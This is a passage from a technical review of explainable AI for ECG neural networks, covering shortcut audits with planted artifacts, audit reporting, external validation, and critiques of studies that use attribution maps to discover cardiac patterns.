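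1. A separate team trains, for example, 40 networks like the one under audit. Twenty learn from data in which an artifact accompanies one diagnosis. The other 20 learn from data in which the same artifact is equally common in all diagnoses.
2. The team varies the artifact. Some should be local, such as a pacemaker-like spike, and others diffuse, such as hum or a filter.
3. The team computes the spurious score of every network to confirm which ones use the artifact.
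4. The auditor examines the networks in random order without knowing how many are faulty, and names the suspected shortcut in each.
5. A second auditor does the same with the networks' outputs but no explanations.

Including the artifact in the data for normal networks prevents the auditor from passing the test merely by noticing it in the recordings. The second auditor shows how much the explanations add. The test should also include weaker shortcuts than those in the image study. The hypertrophy network of Pahde and colleagues would have a spurious score of roughly 0.43, too low to count as faulty under the 0.85 threshold, but a hospital would still want to know about its shortcut.

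Suppose the auditor finds 14 of the 20 shortcuts and raises three false alarms. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 86%, and the false alarm rate is 15%. If one in five models submitted for audit has a shortcut of this kind, a clean result lowers the probability of a shortcut from 20% to about 8%. An alarm raises it to 54%, so the auditor should test for the suspected shortcut directly before anyone rejects the model. These figures apply only to the types of shortcut in the test, since an auditor who finds every spike may still miss filters.

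### What the audit report should state

The result of an audit should be specific enough that another auditor can repeat the audit and a hospital can tell whether the result applies to its patients. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Hypertrophy detector, version 2.1; 12 leads, 10 seconds, 500 samples per second |
| Question | Does the output depend on the recording device or on mains hum? |
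| Method and settings | Integrated gradients of z, flat baseline, 200 steps, signed scores; DFT-LRP with the epsilon rule and its value of ε |
| Tests passed | Maps changed after weight randomization; deletion had more effect than deleting time-shifted stretches |
| Tests failed | Integrated gradients did not locate the P-wave in the measuring task |
| Patients | 1,200 adults from two hospitals; none with pacemakers; 9% excluded because software could not mark the waves |
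| Detection rate | 14 of 20 planted shortcuts, but only one of five involving hum |
| Supported claim | Adding 50 Hz hum changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 in these patients |
| Unsupported claim | The model uses no shortcuts |

The failed test limits what the auditor can say about P-waves, but it does not affect the hum experiment, which doesn't use an attribution map. Listing the failures that affect each claim is therefore more informative than giving an overall grade.

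The procedure of Mussabayeva and colleagues gives a verdict of "no reliance" if the excess vulnerability is below a threshold chosen in advance, or if its confidence interval includes zero. With few patients, the interval may include zero even when the reliance is large. An audit report should therefore give the interval and state "no important reliance" only if the whole interval lies below the threshold.

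Wagner and colleagues propose their sanity checks, combined maps and concept tests as part of certification, alongside the usual performance tests. This is reasonable, provided that the certifying body specifies the tests and pass marks before the developer submits a model. Otherwise the developer could try several attribution methods and submit the most convincing maps. The certifying body could also use the planted-shortcut test to compare auditors.

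Explanations cannot replace external validation, which tests the model on patients from hospitals that did not contribute to its training. Leinonen and colleagues found that the usual method, which randomly divides patients from the same sources into training and test groups, systematically overestimated performance at new hospitals. Leaving each source in turn out of training and testing on it gave estimates with almost no bias, although they varied more. Heatmaps do not estimate performance at new hospitals, and a network that uses no shortcuts can still fail there because the patients are different.

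External validation can also miss a shortcut. In an experiment on recordings of brain activity, Mussabayeva and colleagues made one recording setup more common among patients with a particular diagnosis. The resulting classifier passed the ordinary test and a test on a changed setup, but its AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.22 when the association between setup and diagnosis was reversed. Testing at a new hospital that uses the same device for the same kind of patient would not expose this fault. An external validation should therefore include at least one hospital that assigns its devices differently, or the auditor should reweight the test recordings to reverse the association.

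## Using attributions to find new patterns in ECGs

To find new signs of disease, researchers have to learn something about patients and not only about a network. "This network's age estimate depends on the P-wave in V1" is a finding about a model. "The P-wave in V1 changes with age" is a finding about the heart, and it is true or false whatever any network does. To get from the first to the second, several things have to hold:

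- The network predicts its target well in patients outside its training data.
- The map reflects what the network computes.
- Networks with other starting weights use the same pattern, which is not a given, because maps can change considerably after retraining.
- The pattern comes from the heart and not from the equipment, the selection of patients or mistakes in the labels.
- A measurement that does not involve the network shows the same difference in new patients.

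None of the studies below meets all five conditions.

### Clustering the maps of heart attacks

Wagner and colleagues wanted to know whether maps can reveal subgroups of a disease that the labels do not mention. They started with a subdivision they already knew, infarctions of the front (anterior) and lower (inferior) walls of the heart:

1. They trained a residual network on the five broad classes of PTB-XL, so it learned to recognise infarction but received no information about its location.
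2. They selected recordings with infarction as the only broad class and with only one of the two locations: 702 anterior and 1,250 inferior.
3. They computed saliency maps and averaged them over beats aligned at the R-peak. With 80 time points and 12 leads, each recording had 960 scores.
4. They used principal component analysis to replace the 960 scores with a smaller number of weighted sums that preserved 75% of the variance.
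5. A clustering algorithm divided the recordings into two groups.
6. They matched each group with a location and counted how many recordings were in the right group.

For comparison, they also clustered the averaged beats and the hidden features, which are the network's activations pooled over time.

| What the algorithm clustered | Best algorithm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Gaussian mixture model | 90% |
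| Averaged beats | k-means | 75% |
| Hidden features | Gaussian mixture model | 61% |

Always guessing "inferior" would be right 64% of the time. The hidden features did worse than that, and the beats did only 11 percentage points better.

All three scores are also upper bounds. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that they tried several algorithms and settings for each row and kept the combination that agreed best with the true locations. Someone searching for an unknown subgroup would have no true labels for choosing the settings. Because choosing the best combination favoured all three rows, it is unlikely to explain the whole 15-point gap between maps and beats. A fairer test would fix the settings on infarction and apply them unchanged to another known pair, such as left and right bundle branch block.

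The maps may have done better because they leave out much of the variation between people's beats that has nothing to do with infarction. Principal component analysis keeps whatever varies most, whereas a saliency map is large only where the network responds. The hidden features may have done badly because the training labels did not require the network to separate the two locations. But these locations were fairly easy to separate, since they show in different leads. Subgroups that differ only in the shape of one wave would be harder to find.

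### Two groups within one diagnosis

Wagner and colleagues then applied the method to anteroseptal infarction, which affects the front wall and the septum between the ventricles. It is the most common kind of anterior infarction in PTB-XL, and the dataset does not divide it into subtypes. They clustered the maps from their small convolutional network and their residual network separately, found where the two clusters' average maps differed most, and compared the average ECGs there.

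The analysis of both networks pointed to the region just before the R-peak in V1 to V3. One cluster had no visible R-wave in these leads, while the other still had a small one, in all three leads for the small network and in V2 and V3 for the residual network. Most of the paper's text uses "cluster 1" for the cluster with a remaining R-wave, but one sentence and a figure caption use it for the other, so it is safer to identify the clusters by whether they have a visible R-wave.

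Wagner and colleagues offer two interpretations. One is that the R-wave reflects the severity of the infarction, because a missing R-wave suggests a scar through the full thickness of the wall and a small R-wave suggests a smaller scar. The other is that many patients with a remaining R-wave, especially women, had no infarction. Some ECG changes once read as signs of anteroseptal infarction are now considered normal variants in women.

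The evidence for the second interpretation is weak. Women make up 53% of all patients with this label. In the cluster with a remaining R-wave, they make up 55% for the residual network and 69% for the small one. The two-point difference would be hard to distinguish from chance with fewer than about 2,400 recordings in the cluster, but the 16-point difference would be clear even with 100. However, because the percentages differ, the two networks cannot have put the same patients in this cluster, and Wagner and colleagues do not report how far the clusters overlap.

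They also cite the small network's predictions. In the cluster with a remaining R-wave, its average probability was 0.27 for anterior infarction and 0.41 for a normal ECG, compared with 0.72 and 0.09 for all anteroseptal infarctions. The same network produced the maps, so this is not independent evidence. The clustering may simply have grouped the recordings to which the network gave a low probability of infarction.

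A detailed review of ten women's ECGs from the small network's cluster concluded that they would count as normal variants today. Even if the ten were a random sample, up to 31% of the women in the cluster could have had a real infarction (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The paper also does not describe a blinded review of ECGs from the other cluster.

An ECG alone cannot settle the question. Magnetic resonance imaging with a contrast agent could show which patients have a scar, but PTB-XL contains no such images. A missing R-wave in V2 and V3 is already a textbook criterion for earlier infarction, and one that Wagner and colleagues used in their concept tests. If the second interpretation is right, their main discovery is that some PTB-XL labels are out of date, which is useful to know because many other researchers train on these labels. Cardiologists could check this by rereading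 a random sample of ECGs from both clusters without knowing which cluster each came from.

Wagner and colleagues suggest that the small network exposed the problem more clearly because it had too little capacity to learn every inconsistency in the labels. If so, the most accurate network is not always the best one for discovery.

### The down-slope of the R-wave

In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, Hicks and colleagues used Grad-CAM to trace sex differences to the down-slope of the R-wave. They trained a residual network on ECGs from 8,939 people in one Danish population study and tested it on ECGs from 6,667 people in another. Sex is a good target when looking for new patterns because the labels are reliable.

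They checked the Grad-CAM result by fitting a logistic regression to measured features and by replacing one wave at a time with a straight line from its start to its end.

| Model and input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on QRS duration | 69% |
| Regression on QRS duration and the heights and timing of the R- and S-waves | 73% |
| Network, whole beat | 89% |
| Network, P-wave blanked | 88% |
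| Network, T-wave blanked | 80% |
| Network, QRS complex blanked | 62% |

These results confirm that the QRS complex matters but only partly support the role of the down-slope. Blanking the complex removes its duration, its height and its slope all at once. The regression did not include the slope itself, because Hicks and colleagues reasoned that it can be inferred from the heights and times:

slope = (voltage at the R-peak − voltage at the bottom of the S-wave) / (time from R to S)

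A logistic regression adds up its inputs and cannot divide one by another, so it can only approximate this ratio. The improvement from 69% to 73% could also come from the heights alone. A direct test would be to calculate each person's slope and add it to a regression that already contains the other measurements.

Even the highlight's location is uncertain. Each of the 16 convolutional layers in the network's residual blocks has a filter 50 time points long. Together they cover at least 785 points, more than the 600 in the whole beat. A highlight on the down-slope can therefore mark a place where the network combines information from other parts of the beat. Two physicians later examined Grad-CAM maps from another sex-prediction network and found no consistent highlight.

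Hicks and colleagues accept that the down-slope is probably not the network's only source of information. The regression closed only four of the 20 percentage points between QRS duration and the network in predicting sex, so most of the network's advantage remains unexplained.

### Where networks find age

Several research groups have looked for signs of ageing in ECGs, so their networks and methods can be compared. In *Explainable AI associates ECG aging effects with increased cardiovascular risk*, Hempel, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took a network trained to predict age from the ECGs of more than 1.5 million Brazilian patients and applied it to a German population study. The average error was 8.15 years. They then averaged integrated gradients over aligned beats.

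In V1, the P-wave raised the predicted age. The 30 ms on either side of the R-peak lowered it, and the next 60 ms raised it again. In V4, the R-peak and the T-wave raised it. Amplitude bias might explain why the R-peak was important in V4, but it cannot easily explain why the small P-wave was important in V1.

Hempel and colleagues compared these maps with four measurements known to increase with age: the durations of the P-wave and the QRS complex, the PR interval, and the QT interval corrected for heart rate. All four differed significantly (p < 0.001) between people whose age the network overestimated by more than eight years and people whose age it underestimated by more than eight years. But the groups overlapped heavily. The low p-values don't show that the differences were large, because with 3,000 people in each group, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would also give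 p < 0.001. Hempel and colleagues conclude that the network must also use other, smaller effects. They do not identify these effects, although any new finding would have to come from them.

The predicted age contains information about health. After adjustment for actual age and sex, the death rate was 41% higher in people whose age the network overestimated than in those whose age it estimated correctly, and 36% lower in those whose age it underestimated. This supports using the prediction as a risk marker, but it doesn't show that the P-wave explains the link with death. To test this, researchers could add the measured P-wave features to the same survival analysis and see whether the predicted age is still associated with the death rate.

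Attributions in two other studies also highlighted the P-wave. Berger and colleagues computed plain gradients for a transformer. Average importance was 0.127 for the P-wave and 0.133 for the segment after it, compared with 0.081 for the QRS complex and 0.063 for the T-wave. The P-wave scored highest in V1. In *Using explainable AI to investigate electrocardiogram changes during healthy aging*, Ott, Schaubelt and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network on lead II from 1,095 healthy people. Their saliency maps highlighted the P-wave in every age group.

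This agreement is better evidence than any single map, because the studies used three network designs and two types of attribution method. But the studies are not fully independent. About 79% of Berger and colleagues' public recordings come from CODE-15%, a subset of the Brazilian database used to develop the network that Hempel and colleagues explained. Ott and colleagues used separate data, but about half of their participants were under 30, and the four oldest age groups contain only 39 recordings.

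Disease is another possible explanation. In the German study, people whose age the network overestimated had 2.7 times the odds of diagnosed atrial fibrillation, so the network may partly be detecting diseased atria, which are more common in old age. The result in healthy volunteers makes disease less likely to be the whole explanation. Berger and colleagues also found that their network predicted slightly younger ages for people with an earlier heart attack or stroke than for healthy people of the same age and sex, so predicted age is not a simple measure of wear on the heart.

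Ott and colleagues also trained a tree-based model on measured features, including heart rate variability over the whole recording. It did about as well as the network (AUROC 0.77 and 0.74). It also revealed that breathing rate declines with age, which the network could not have detected because it received only three seconds at a time, too short to measure breathing. The network's maps show which part of those three seconds was most useful, not which part of the ECG changes most with age.

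### Clusters inside the network

Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, cluster moments within a recording instead of whole patients. They take the activations of a network's last three blocks, stretch them to the same length and join them, so that each moment has one long list of numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the moments into 20 clusters. The result is a coloured strip along the ECG, where stretches that the network represents in a similar way have the same colour. The method also calculates how uncertain the assignment is at each time t:

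u(t) = −Σ_k P_k(t) × ln P_k(t)

P_k(t) is the probability of cluster *k*, which depends on the distance to the cluster's centre. The uncertainty is 0 if one cluster is certain and about 3 if all 20 are equally likely.

The strip does not depend on any output, unlike an attribution map, so it shows what the network distinguishes but not what it uses for a diagnosis. To connect the two, Boubekki and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier, on only the share of each recording that each cluster occupied. On the five broad classes of PTB-XL, this classifier was right 87% of the time, compared with 86% for the network and 77% for a random forest trained on the raw signal. Answering "no" to every label would score about 75%. The classifier also agreed with 93% of the network's answers. The clusters therefore retain most of the information the network needs, although this network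 was not especially good, with an AUROC of 0.79.

They repeated the analysis on a network that predicts age from ECGs. Two clusters dominated the ECGs of people predicted to be very young and almost disappeared above a predicted age of 40. Another group of clusters covered more than 30% of the recording when the predicted age was above 60. In a 35-year-old whose predicted age was 57, the end of the QRS complex fell into a cluster typical of older people. Such a segment is a candidate for closer study, but an expert still has to work out what the cluster's members have in common before it can be named.

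Two of the 20 clusters contained only padding. The study reports that the clusters, apparently including these two, correlate significantly with predicted age. With 5,779 recordings, even a correlation of 0.03 is significant, so the effect may be negligible. But recordings in this database last either seven or ten seconds, and the amount of padding depends on that length rather than on the heart. Researchers should rule out padding as a shortcut before interpreting the other clusters.

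*Prognostic Significance and Associations of Neural Network–Derived Electrocardiographic Features* combines clustering with attribution. The researchers sorted patients into three groups and averaged the Grad-CAM maps of 1,000 ECGs near the groups' centres. The end of the QRS complex and the T-wave were most important for recognising the group with the highest mortality. The researchers suggest that delayed depolarization and uneven repolarization could explain the deaths. Measuring both in every patient, including those far from the centres whose ECGs were not included in the averaged maps, would test this idea.

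### Confirming a candidate pattern

Suppose a map suggests that the P-wave in V1 lasts longer in older people. A researcher could test this as follows:

1. **Set patients aside first.** Search for patterns in one part of the data and leave the rest untouched. A map with 12 leads, five segments and ten age groups has 600 cells. If each had a 5% chance of standing out by accident, about 30 would.
2. **Repeat the map.** Train about ten networks from different random seeds, and at least one with another design. Use attribution methods from different families, such as saliency and integrated gradients. Report how many networks show the pattern, not just the clearest example.
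3. **Alter the ECG.** Lengthen the P-wave by 10 ms and check whether the predicted age rises. Make a change of the same size to the T-wave as a control. Berger and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, along with several attribution methods, before anyone draws biological conclusions from their maps.
4. **Measure the feature directly.** Define the start and end of the P-wave and the direction of the expected difference in writing, then measure the patients set aside in step 1. Use two measurement programs and compare their results.
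5. **Compare it with what is already known.** Check whether the feature still improves the prediction after accounting for established measurements, and for disease, medication, body size and recording device.
6. **Test it in new patients.** Use another hospital with different equipment. For a disease, confirm the diagnosis with a test other than the ECG, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging.

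The first three steps concern the model, so a pattern that passes them may still be a peculiarity of the training data. Unlike them, the fourth step can show a difference between people without relying on a network. That difference should be reported as an effect size with a confidence interval, for example "2 ms longer per decade of age, 95% interval 1.5 to 2.5" (invented figures), because almost any difference is statistically significant in a large enough dataset.

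A failure in step 4 or 6 is also informative. If P-wave duration does not differ in the new patients but the network still predicts their age well, the network must be using something else, possibly the shape of the P-wave. The researcher can test this by changing the shape while keeping the duration fixed. If the network's predictions also fail in the new patients, a shortcut or a difference between the populations is the more likely explanation.
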